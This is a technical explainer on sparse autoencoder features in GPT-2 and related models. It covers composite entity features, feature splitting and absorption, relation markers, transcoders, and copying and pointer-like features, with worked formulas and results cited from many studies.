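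| Features in the dictionary | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Active on a blue square (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Three extra features lower the sparsity penalty on every input. But the number of extra features needed grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 general features or 100 composite ones, and adding ten sizes raises those numbers to 30 and 1,000.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the smallest version of this problem, with two sets of two concepts. The autoencoders learned pairs at almost every learning rate and penalty tried. When 75% of the inputs contained a single concept, more of the autoencoders learned the single concepts, but many still learned pairs. This case is special because there are as many possible pairs (2 × 2) as single concepts (2 + 2), so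 a dictionary of pairs needs no extra entries. Anders and colleagues also acknowledge that when every input is a pair, the pairs are arguably the natural units of the data. They expect autoencoders to learn the single concepts when there are many possible pairs and each is rare.

Fifty nationalities, 100 occupations and 10 historical periods give 50,000 possible combinations, twice the number of features in one of Bloom's dictionaries. Nearly all of these combinations go unmentioned in real text, and the few that come up often tend to belong to particular well-known people. Each mention of the same person brings roughly the same attributes in roughly the same proportions. If "Einstein" always comes with "scientist", "German", "famous" and "twentieth century", one feature can cover every mention and halve the penalty from 4λ to 2λ, and the dictionary doesn't need a general feature for German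 scientists of the twentieth century.

### When a combination is worth a slot

A composite feature that replaces *k* equally strong concepts, and is active on a share *p* of tokens, lowers the average penalty per token by

$$\lambda\, p\,(k - \sqrt{k})$$

The France feature from layer 7 is active on 0.036% of tokens and the "Abe" feature from layer 2 on 0.004%. If each replaced four concepts, the first would reduce the sparsity penalty by about 0.0007λ per token and the second by about 0.00008λ. A frequent combination of concepts therefore justifies its own feature much more easily than a rare one.

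Composite features for particular entities also compete for dictionary slots with concepts that have no feature yet. With λ = 0.1, adding a feature for a missing concept of strength one reduces the loss by 0.90 each time the concept occurs. Replacing four existing features with a composite reduces it by only 0.19, so if both occur equally often, adding the missing concept reduces the loss nearly five times as much. A small dictionary should therefore use most of its slots for concepts it would otherwise miss. Composites should become common as the dictionary grows and the remaining concepts get rarer.

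*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out how a dictionary's features should be divided among concepts when a concept can use more than one, with each extra feature reducing the error by less than the one before. More common concepts should get more features, but less than in proportion to their frequency. For example, if doubling a concept's features halves its remaining error, a concept 100 times as common as another gets 10 times as many features. Concepts below a certain frequency get none. If extra features reduce the error slowly enough, much of a larger dictionary goes to finer versions of common concepts, and the number of concepts it covers grows more slowly than its size.

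When a dictionary has plenty of room for features, training can favour one for a combination of concepts even if it adds little. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove this for the L1 loss in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start with a dictionary that has a separate feature for each of *k* concepts and can already rebuild every vector. The L1 penalty shrinks each activation a little, which leaves a small error along each concept's direction. A new feature along the sum of these directions overlaps with all the errors at once. Its overlap with the total error is √*k* times that of any single feature, which is just enough for the gain in accuracy to exceed the penalty on the new activation. Adding the feature therefore lowers the loss, even though the dictionary can't represent anything it couldn't before. The proof assumes an ideal encoder and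 evenly spread inputs, and it doesn't cover TopK.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) suggest judging a dictionary by how many bits it takes to record which features are active and how strongly. They compare a dictionary with one feature each for concepts A and B to one that adds a third feature for "A and B together". The third feature always lowers L0, by exactly the share of tokens where both concepts are present, but it doesn't always shorten the description.

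For example, suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, and count only the bits needed to record whether each feature is active. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens. Adding a third feature that replaces both when they coincide lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If they coincide on 5% of tokens, the third feature lowers L0 to 0.15 and shortens the description to 0.859 bits. By description length, a "German scientist" feature would be worthwhile only if the two concepts occur together more often than chance would predict, whereas it lowers L0 either way.

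Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a rough upper bound for a whole dictionary with *D* features, if each activation takes *B* bits:

$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For Bloom's layer 8 dictionary, with about 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits per activation, this comes to 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for writing out GPT-2's 768 numbers at the same precision. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active feature, so it reduces the total only if it also removes about three of the 65. Minimising L0 alone sets no such limit on dictionary size. It would eventually lead to a separate feature for every possible passage of text, and these features would not generalise.

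### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If these arguments are right, larger dictionaries should contain both new concepts and new combinations of old ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on Bloom's series of eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. All were trained on the same 300 million tokens of web text with the same L1 penalty, so size is the main difference between them.

Leask and colleagues used a method called stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They first added features one at a time from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature dictionary. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the stitched version was adding it twice.

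Testing every combination of features would take too long, but the cosine similarity between decoder directions offers a shortcut. Adding a feature to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction already there, and usually harmed it otherwise. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features were novel, and adding them all reduced the smaller dictionary's squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. On text where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one.

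The other features have to replace features in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked each of them to every feature in the smaller dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then swapped whole linked groups at once. These swaps almost always lowered L0, as one would expect if the larger dictionary describes the same information with fewer active features. Their effect on reconstruction accuracy is less clear. The swaps improved it on average as Leask and colleagues moved from 768 to 12,288 features, but they report in an appendix that individual swaps generally made it worse.

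Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one broad feature linked to several narrow ones. In others, a single feature in the larger dictionary was close to several features in the smaller one, as expected of a composite. Both can also happen at once. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed in their one-layer model that features "may both split and merge" as a dictionary grows.

Across the series, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but L0 stayed between 42 and 44 after the third dictionary. Novel features raise L0 and swaps lower it, so the two may roughly cancel out. A steady L0 therefore isn't evidence that a larger dictionary has the same kind of features as a smaller one.

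### What an "Einstein" feature contains

Leask and colleagues then examined the composites directly by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary, treating each direction as if it were a vector from the model. The meta-SAE has only 2,304 units, too few to give each direction its own, so it has to build the directions from parts that many of them share. It used about four units per direction on average.

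| Feature in GPT-2 small | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | fame; Germany; science; astronomy; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | sport; leagues; actions and activities; Ireland; an initial R |
| Android | operating systems; phones; cities in California |

The capital E in the Einstein feature comes from his name, and the other parts describe the man. All six parts are present whenever the text mentions Einstein, so one direction can contain them. If each part had a strength of 1 and they were all at right angles, six separate features would need activations adding up to 6, while the single feature would need only √6, or about 2.4. Some of the parts also link the feature to other scientists and other Germans, who share them.

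To check that the parts make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen features, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that most decompositions are related to the feature, but weaker evidence that they are precise, because the four wrong answers were random features. For example, "science, German, famous" is enough to distinguish a feature for Einstein from one for a punctuation mark. A harder test would use similar features as the wrong answers, such as Heisenberg and Planck.

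The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so nearly half is missing from these lists. The rest of the Einstein direction could be unique to Einstein, or could consist of more general parts that 2,304 units are too few to capture. The parts that the meta-SAE does find seem to resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the closest direction from such a dictionary, and retrained only the encoder, the decompositions were almost as accurate. Many features in the large dictionary are therefore approximate sums of features from a small one.

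### How features split

Splitting adds narrow features to larger dictionaries even when the original feature doesn't look like a combination of several. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. With 4,096 features, there were three. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more. Similarly, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted words such as "denominator", split into versions for separate fields. The one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

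Splitting of this kind does little harm. If a broad feature for names splits into features for first names and surnames, a researcher who finds both can still account for everything the broad feature covered. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a similar example from Gemma 2 2B in *A is for Absorption*, where one feature responds to tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another to those that begin with a capital "L". They also found a more troublesome form, in which the general feature survives but fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover.

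### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Chanin and colleagues chose first letters because the correct answer is always known. They prompted models for the first letter of a word, such as "dog", and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the residual stream vectors at the word itself. This gave a direction for each letter. They then looked for the feature that best matched each direction, using several hundred public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They did not do this for GPT-2.

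In a layer 3 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a feature for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. When Chanin and colleagues removed feature 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped far more than when they removed any other feature. When they took the S direction out of feature 1085 and removed only the rest, the effect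 was no longer significant.

This is feature absorption, and the loss explains it. Call the general concept *g* ("starts with S") and the specific one *s* ("short"), with directions of length one at right angles. Whenever *s* is present, so is *g*. Suppose the two occur together on a share *p*₁₁ of tokens and *g* occurs without *s* on a share *p*₁₀. Two separate features must both activate on "short", and the average sum of activations is 2*p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀. Now change the dictionary in two steps:

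1. Add the direction *g* to the decoder direction of the "short" feature, so that this feature alone rebuilds *g* + *s*.
2. Subtract *s* from the encoder row of the "starts with S" feature. On "short", its score becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so it is inactive there. On every other word with S, its score is still 1.

The reconstruction remains exact, and the average sum falls to *p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀. Chanin and colleagues prove that the sum falls steadily between the first dictionary and the second, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. In their proof, the new decoder direction can have a length greater than one. If its length must stay at one, the "short" feature needs an activation of √2, and the sum falls to √2*p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀. This reduction is smaller, but the sum still falls at every step between the two dictionaries.

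An experiment on artificial data, with four concepts and an autoencoder with four features, confirmed the absorption effect. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside a more common one, the common concept's feature stopped activating whenever the rarer concept was present. Absorption was only partial when the common concept varied in strength, because one fixed direction can't represent every ratio between the two concepts' strengths. The common concept's feature then activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were at full strength, as a small correction, and turned off when the common concept was at 0.75. Weaker absorption occurred even when the rarer concept appeared alone 5% of the time.

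Absorption occurred in every language model dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. It includes a word only if all the main features for its letter are completely inactive and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

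Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 24,576 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 120 active per token. On the first-letter test, the best standard dictionary showed full absorption in 21.4% of cases. For ten families of concepts, including countries, US cities and languages, they also measured how much of a family's representation came from features other than its main ones. This share averaged 53% for TopK, 55% for a variant that applies the cap across a batch of tokens, and 46% for a design with nested dictionaries. They don't break the main result down by family, so the figure for countries alone could be higher or lower.

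### Why a general feature can seem to be missing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small has a general feature for countries. They run prompts about France, Japan and Germany, and find a separate feature for each country but none that is active on all three names. This wouldn't show that the model treats each country separately, because a general country feature could still exist and be active on Bolivia and Laos if the three specific features have absorbed "country".

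The choice of test cases makes this mistake more likely, because researchers tend to write prompts about frequently mentioned countries, which are also the most likely to have their own features. In an invented example, 20 common countries account for 6,000 of 10,000 mentions, and about 175 others account for the rest. A country feature that is active on all but the 20 common countries covers roughly 90% of countries, but its recall, counted by mentions, is 40%.

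Lists of top passages don't reveal the gap either, since they show only where a feature is active. Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries with few active features tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall. A feature labelled "countries" with the same pattern would respond almost only to countries, but not to all of them.

A better search starts by training a probe for "country" on GPT-2's own vectors and checking whether it works on France and Japan. If it does, the researcher can then measure how much each active feature contributes to the probe's direction, by multiplying the feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe's. A feature that is only weakly aligned with the probe can still contribute enough if its activation is high, as happened with "short", where the cosine was 0.12. If most of the "country" direction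 at "France" comes from the France feature, the general concept is present and the dictionary represents it as part of that feature.

### Does the model itself store facts by entity?

Some of the narrowness could also come from GPT-2 itself, not just from the dictionary. To give Paris as the capital of France, a model must connect Paris to France in particular, because "European" and "country" together don't identify France. The enrichment that Geva and colleagues observed at the last token of a name must similarly depend on the specific name.

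Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the narrow features are the real ones. On this view, an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, with similar ones lying close together. A small dictionary can only summarise each cluster, so a general feature for "the" in mathematics would be a summary of several specific ones, each with its own effect on the next word. The composites that Leask and colleagues found are evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries simply recover these specific features, but they don't rule out that the model has some narrow features of its own.

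Near the input, training almost certainly favours features for specific entities because the model's activation vector still consists largely of the token's own embedding. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) identified 364 features in GPT-2 small that each respond to one token and its close variants, such as "Manhattan" or "Egyptian", and 331 of them were in layer 0. The number drops sharply in later layers. A France feature at layer 7 needs a different explanation, because by then the model has had seven layers to add attributes to the vector.

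Features often reappear when training is repeated, but this doesn't show that the model uses them as units. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features in a GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in another of the same size, and Bricken and colleagues found similar features in two separately trained one-layer models. But the combinations that reduce the penalty most depend on the text, which was the same each time, so the same composites would appear whether or not the model uses them as units. Disagreement between dictionaries is more informative. EleutherAI, a research organisation, suggests that dictionaries trained from different random starting points can learn different features where several patterns of absorption lower the loss about equally. In those cases at least, the model can't be what determines the choice of features, because the dictionaries were all trained on the same model.

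Changing the training method while keeping GPT-2 fixed is a stronger test. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single decoder directions with groups of six and limited the number of active groups, so that describing one concept with several numbers carries no extra penalty. At the same layer, full absorption on the first-letter test fell from 21.4% to 8.7%, and average absorption for concept families fell to 23.9%. The second result partly reflects group size, since it was 43.4% with groups of two. The drop on the first-letter test is harder to attribute to group size, because that test scores individual directions for every dictionary. At least part of the absorption in GPT-2 dictionaries therefore comes from the training method. *MetaSAEs* (2026) targets composite features instead. It trains a dictionary together with a meta-SAE, penalises any feature that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild from shared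 parts, and reports that the features become less composite. If entity features persisted under such a penalty without a large loss of accuracy, that would suggest they come from the model.

Removing one part of a feature tests whether the model uses the parts separately. In the spelling experiment on "short", the feature no longer affected the first letter once its S direction was removed, so Gemma 2 2B reads the letter from a direction that many words share. The equivalent test in GPT-2 would remove the "German" part of the Einstein feature. If predictions about his nationality changed and those about physics didn't, the model would be representing Einstein as a sum of general concepts, and the single feature would be a product of the dictionary. If both changed together, or neither did, storage by entity would become more plausible.

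Invented entities provide another way to test for absorption, because no dictionary can have a feature for a country that a researcher has just made up. After a sentence introducing "Velmora" as a small country in Europe, general features for "country" and "European" should activate on the name if GPT-2 represents those concepts separately. If the same features are inactive on "France", where a probe still detects both concepts, absorption is the likely reason.

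## Can a feature stand for an operation?

Finding the capital of a country is an operation: the same step gives Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The weights of the attention heads and MLPs carry out this step, but a dictionary for the residual stream decomposes only the vectors before and after it. The dictionary may therefore have features for France, for Paris, and for the prompt's request for a capital, but no feature that performs the lookup.

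### States and the maps between them

A toy model makes the argument concrete. Let *f*, *j*, *p* and *t* be the directions for France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo, each of length one and at right angles to the others. A layer can store both capitals in one matrix:

$$W = p f^\top + t j^\top$$

Multiplying *W* by *f* gives *p*, and multiplying it by *j* gives *t*. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, so the vector for France changes from *f* to *f* + *p*. A dictionary trained on activations from before this layer would have features for the two countries, and one trained on activations from after it would also have features for the two cities. Neither would have a feature for the lookup, because the lookup is the matrix *W* and is not contained in any activation vector.

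Real prompts also ask about languages and continents, so the model needs some record of which attribute to look up. Let *c* be a direction that is present whenever the prompt asks for a capital. A neuron in an MLP can then compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(f \cdot x + c \cdot x - 1)$$

and add *h* times the Paris direction. Its value is 1 when the vector contains both France and *c*, and 0 when it contains only one of them. The direction *c* is part of the vector, so a dictionary can have a feature for it. Such a feature is a marker for the relation. Removing it would stop every capital lookup at once, which in an experiment would look much like removing the operation. But the marker contains no capitals. If someone deleted the neurons and kept the marker, the feature would still activate on the right prompts and the model would no longer know any of the answers.

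Whether a feature that marks an operation also "stands for" it is partly a matter of definition, but regardless of the definition, a feature by itself can only add one fixed direction, scaled by its activation. A copying feature can't add "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so later layers have to supply the word. If this is right, features that work across many words should act through later layers, and features close to the output should mostly be specific to one word.

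Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) write in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders separate the concepts in a model's activations, but that nothing in their training makes the steps between activations easier to read. They add that feature absorption is unlikely to be a property of the model's own computation.

### Markers for a relation

Agarwal's experiments showed that in larger models, the last token's vector specifies the relation many layers before it specifies the answer. A marker feature could therefore represent the relation. The evidence for such features in GPT-2 depends heavily on how researchers look for them.

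In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for four relations between words: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (from "dog" to "animal") and hyponyms (from "dog" to "beagle"). They put 1,000 word pairs for each relation and 1,000 unrelated pairs into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", then trained probes to tell the five groups apart. At the best layer of GPT-2, the probes correctly classified 73% of antonym pairs but only 54% of synonym pairs; chance was 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 98% and 74%. The signal was spread over the middle layers without a clear peak.

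Diera and Scherp then selected the features with the most weight in a probe, up to 1% of the dictionary, and either removed them or added them to sentences with unrelated words. This reliably changed the relation that the probe detected in Llama, but the changes were weak or unstable in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. They measured the effects on the probe, not on the model's predictions, so even the Llama result doesn't show that the model uses the features. Their sentences also contained both words and never prompted for the relation, so GPT-2 had little need to compute it. A prompt such as "The capital of France is" names the relation and can't be answered without it, so it may well produce a clearer marker of the relation.

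Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tested prompts of that kind. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies and asked it about six relations: birth city, birth date, employer, university, major and work city. They first trained a dictionary on the model's activations in the usual way, then trained it further with labels. In this second stage, they trained each of six features, called slots, to be the most active slot for one relation, and left another 10,000 features free to represent everything else. Additional loss terms penalized correlation between the slots and the free features and trained the slots to help predict the answer.

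The training questions used two templates, and the test questions used two others with different wording, such as "alma mater" in place of "university". At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for 91.2% of the test questions, compared with 100% of questions in the familiar wording. At layer 0, the correct slot was the most active for 16.5%, which is no better than guessing among six slots. The layer 6 slots therefore respond to something more general than the words in the training questions.

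Yang and colleagues also tested whether the slots affect the answer. They added a multiple of a different slot's decoder direction to the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j$$

A swap counted as successful if the model then gave the correct answer for the new relation and the same person. For example, when the question was about a date of birth, adding the university direction changed the answer from a date to "Wesleyan University". With α = 2 at layer 6, 84.7% of swaps succeeded, although the paper's abstract reports 94.8%.

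This is what one would expect of a marker. The university direction is the same for everyone, but it led to a different university for each person, so the university's name must have come from the rest of the model. The failed swaps also support this interpretation. Of the 154 swaps that failed at α = 2, 116 still gave the right kind of answer, such as the wrong city. At α = 10, only 23% of swaps succeeded, but 83% of the failures gave the right kind of answer. In one failure, the question asked where a person went to college, and the swap was to the direction for their major. The model answered "Geography" when the person's major was "Physical Therapy", so the marker had selected the type of answer but the lookup had failed.

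A feature can also track the relation without controlling it. When Yang and colleagues left out the term that discourages correlations with the free features, the slots still identified the relation in 68.9% of the questions with new wording, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded. Presumably the free features carried the part of the signal that the later layers used.

In a second experiment, GPT-2 had to combine two relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots identified the correct relation at both steps every time. During training, the slots became accurate well before the model could answer new questions, so the vectors specified which lookup to make before the model could perform it reliably.

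None of this shows that an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary has such features. In the same fine-tuned model, a dictionary trained without labels spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features. Yang and colleagues say that the labels produced the one-to-one match, which need not reflect how the model organises relations. Fine-tuning on six relations also puts more pressure on a model to separate them than training on ordinary web text does. The experiment does show that GPT-2 can represent a relation in a usable form, and that training a dictionary only for reconstruction and sparsity doesn't give that relation its own feature.

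### Features for copying words

Dictionaries of attention outputs come closer to representing operations than residual stream dictionaries do, because they decompose what the heads have just moved from earlier tokens. For example, the "board" feature in GELU-2L predicts a repeat of "board".

This feature represents copying one particular word, "board". When Kissane and colleagues tested it on random text that repeats, where the model could copy every token, it was active only where "board" came next, so it doesn't stand for copying in general. It doesn't stand for the word in general either, because it was inactive on "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model predicts "board" although the word hasn't appeared. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, the feature activated.

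To count similar features for other words, Kissane and colleagues selected 586 features that came mainly from a single attention head. For each one, they found the word it promotes most and tested whether the feature is active just before repeats of that word but not before its first appearance. Of the 586 features, 450 met their criterion, compared with 3 of 500 features that the head contributed little to.

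One head copies hundreds of different words, so the general copying operation is in its weights. The dictionary's features represent the results of that operation, with a separate feature for each word. This is probably partly because the dictionary decomposes the second of GELU-2L's two layers, after which little of the model remains that could turn a general "copy" signal into a particular word.

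GPT-2 small has more layers and more varied attention features. Kissane and colleagues didn't repeat the count for GPT-2 small, but their descriptions suggest how specific each type of feature is.

| Type of feature in GPT-2 small | Layer | What it does | Specific to one word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Activates on a token that has appeared before | Not reported |
| Position relative to "and" | 5 | Activates on a repeated name that earlier stood before or after "and" | Not to one name, but to "and" |
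| Succession | 9 | Promotes the next item in a sequence, such as 17 after 16 | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Common phrase | 9 | Promotes "half" in phrases such as "two and a half" | Yes |
| Name mover | Later layers | Promotes a name that appeared earlier | Yes, to one name |
| Suppression | 10 | Makes a word that appeared earlier less likely | Yes, in the example shown |

The feature types that directly promote or suppress a word are in the later layers and are mostly specific to one word. The clearest general features are in layer 5, and they affect the prediction only through later attention heads. This pattern fits the argument about fixed directions, though the table includes only types the researchers happened to notice.

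The layer 5 features help GPT-2 small complete sentences that mention "John and Mary" and later break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly prefers "Mary", which requires it to detect that "John" appears twice. Earlier work had found that the model carries information about the position of the repeated name but hadn't established what that information was. Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time and found three whose removal noticeably reduced the preference for the correct name. All three seemed to depend on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

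They confirmed this without using the features. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from a different sentence. The new sentence had different names and extra text in two places, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, relative to removing these outputs. When the new sentence differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%. The signal is general across names but depends on the word "and". It is still a marker, since later heads use it to decide which name to attend to and then copy that name themselves.

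Attention heads don't correspond neatly to single operations either. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. One head in layer 10, for instance, copies digits and helps complete web addresses. If operations are in the weights, they overlap there, so listing the heads isn't enough to find them.

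### Dictionaries that model a layer

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that models the step itself. It takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

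where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's prediction and $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i*. The formula differs from the loss of a sparse autoencoder only in its target, but this changes what a feature is. In an autoencoder, a feature detects something in a vector and then adds it to the reconstruction of the same vector. In a transcoder, the feature detects something in the input and adds something else to the output. A feature could detect "France, and the prompt asks for a capital" and add "Paris", which makes it a small rule.

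Two ordinary dictionaries, one before an MLP and one after it, don't provide such rules. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps to activate some feature after it. Swapping activations can show this link on one sentence, but on another sentence, English surnames might activate the later feature too, or Polish surnames might fail to activate it. Each MLP neuron's activation depends on the whole input vector, so the strength of the link changes with the text.

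Transcoders avoid this for links between features at the same token. The direct contribution of an earlier feature *i* to a later one *i′* is

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_{i'})$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and $e_{i'}$ is the encoder row of the later one. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The second factor is a fixed number that a researcher can calculate without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues used such calculations to work out what one layer 8 feature in GPT-2 small responds to before they read any of its passages. It drew on earlier features for semicolons, surnames and years, and they guessed correctly that it activates on semicolons between academic citations. The method can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another, because it takes the attention pattern as given.

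Dunefsky and colleagues then applied the method to a known skill of GPT-2 small. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 37. The MLP in layer 10 matters most for this, so they examined its transcoder features on all 100 possible starting years. The three features whose activation varied most each responded to a range of starting years and promoted the years that follow. Keeping only a handful of features preserved most of the model's performance, while many more of the MLP's own neurons were needed to match it. This advantage disappeared at the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally and harmed the prediction.

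No single feature here means "greater than", because each feature's decoder direction is fixed. A feature that promoted every year from 38 on would be correct when the starting year is 1737 but wrong when it is 1760. The transcoder therefore needs several features that cover different ranges to follow the starting year. The set as a whole represents the comparison, even though each feature has a clear meaning.

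Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* extended this work using a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the input to one MLP and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The transcoder had 49,152 features for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The researchers chose features that mattered for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the starting year.

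| Feature | Starting years where it has an effect | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Almost any | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, which is often wrong for this task |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The first feature is broad, but it doesn't compare anything, since it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Feature 349410 looks like a lookup table entry for a single year. Goodfire expects other prompts to reveal many more narrow features like feature 461858. The individual neurons that earlier researchers studied in GPT-2 small were less specialised and tended to promote years above the starting year across a wider range.

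Narrow features can therefore appear even when a dictionary models the operation and not just the vectors around it. The sparsity penalty may be part of the reason, as it is for entities. One rule that fits the year 11 exactly can replace several broad rules that together give the same output, so fewer features need to be active. Selecting features on a single prompt also favours those that fit that prompt.

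Feature 399423 is the most abstract of the group. The passages that activate it most strongly contain pairs of opposites, and it activates on "and" in "pros and cons" and on "or" in "right or wrong". The Goodfire researchers suggest that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even numbers as one case. But a polysemantic feature with two unrelated triggers would fit the same evidence. Testing other opposites that involve numbers, such as positive and negative, could help distinguish these explanations.

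Labels are also less reliable for these features. The top passages for feature 349410 include many numbers other than 11. Those for feature 425104 suggest that it makes a proper comparison, but its effect on the output doesn't show this. Goodfire suspects this is because the analysis measures each feature's effect in isolation, while the features interact in the model.

Farnik and colleagues keep the two ordinary dictionaries, one on each side of an MLP, but train them together so that each output feature depends on few input features. They do this by adding a penalty on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. With 32 features active on each side, each token has at most 1,024 links between input and output features. In Pythia models, the penalty removed most of the strong links with little loss of accuracy. It worked much less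 well on a model with random weights, which suggests that the Pythia models learn sparse links between features in training. The features still represent states, and the links between them represent the operation.

### Stored facts and operations in Gemma 2 2B

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of features for facts and features for operations, though in Gemma 2 2B, a larger model than GPT-2. The study used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each for the residual stream after layer 12. One was a standard ReLU dictionary, one used TopK, and the third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, combines nested dictionaries with a cap on activity across a batch of tokens.

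They borrow two terms from programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a feature for Paris that matters whether the text is about capitals or tourism. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying whichever word came next last time. To find pointer-like features, they used four tasks:

- **Sequence copying.** A random series of words appears twice, and the answer is the word that followed it the first time.
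- **Word content.** The prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, for example "produce" and "smell" with "find". The answer is the label for the triggers hidden in a new list.
- **Made-up rules.** The prompt states rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one.
- **Translation.** After several examples, the model translates a new word. This task is a mixture, because the prompt sets the operation but the translation is stored knowledge.

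For each task, the researchers built 50,000 prompts that Gemma answers correctly and divided them into 1,000 families, with the prompts in each family sharing a template or a set of examples. They selected a feature if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. A feature for one word would not meet these criteria, since the words change from prompt to prompt. The value-like features came from the RAVEL city test, in which researchers search for features that can change the country the model gives for a city.

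| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK | Accuracy after removing the TopK set | Same, for control sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 5 | 5 | 4 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word content | 25 | 9 | 14 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Made-up rules | 78 | 22 | 20 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| City and country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 | not part of this test | not part of this test |

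The first three columns of numbers give the features selected. The last two show that accuracy depends on these small sets. Accuracy was 100% before any features were removed. On the word content task, removing nine TopK features reduced it to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity had little effect. Removing the sets from the ReLU dictionary had less effect, and accuracy was still 95.7% without its five copying features.

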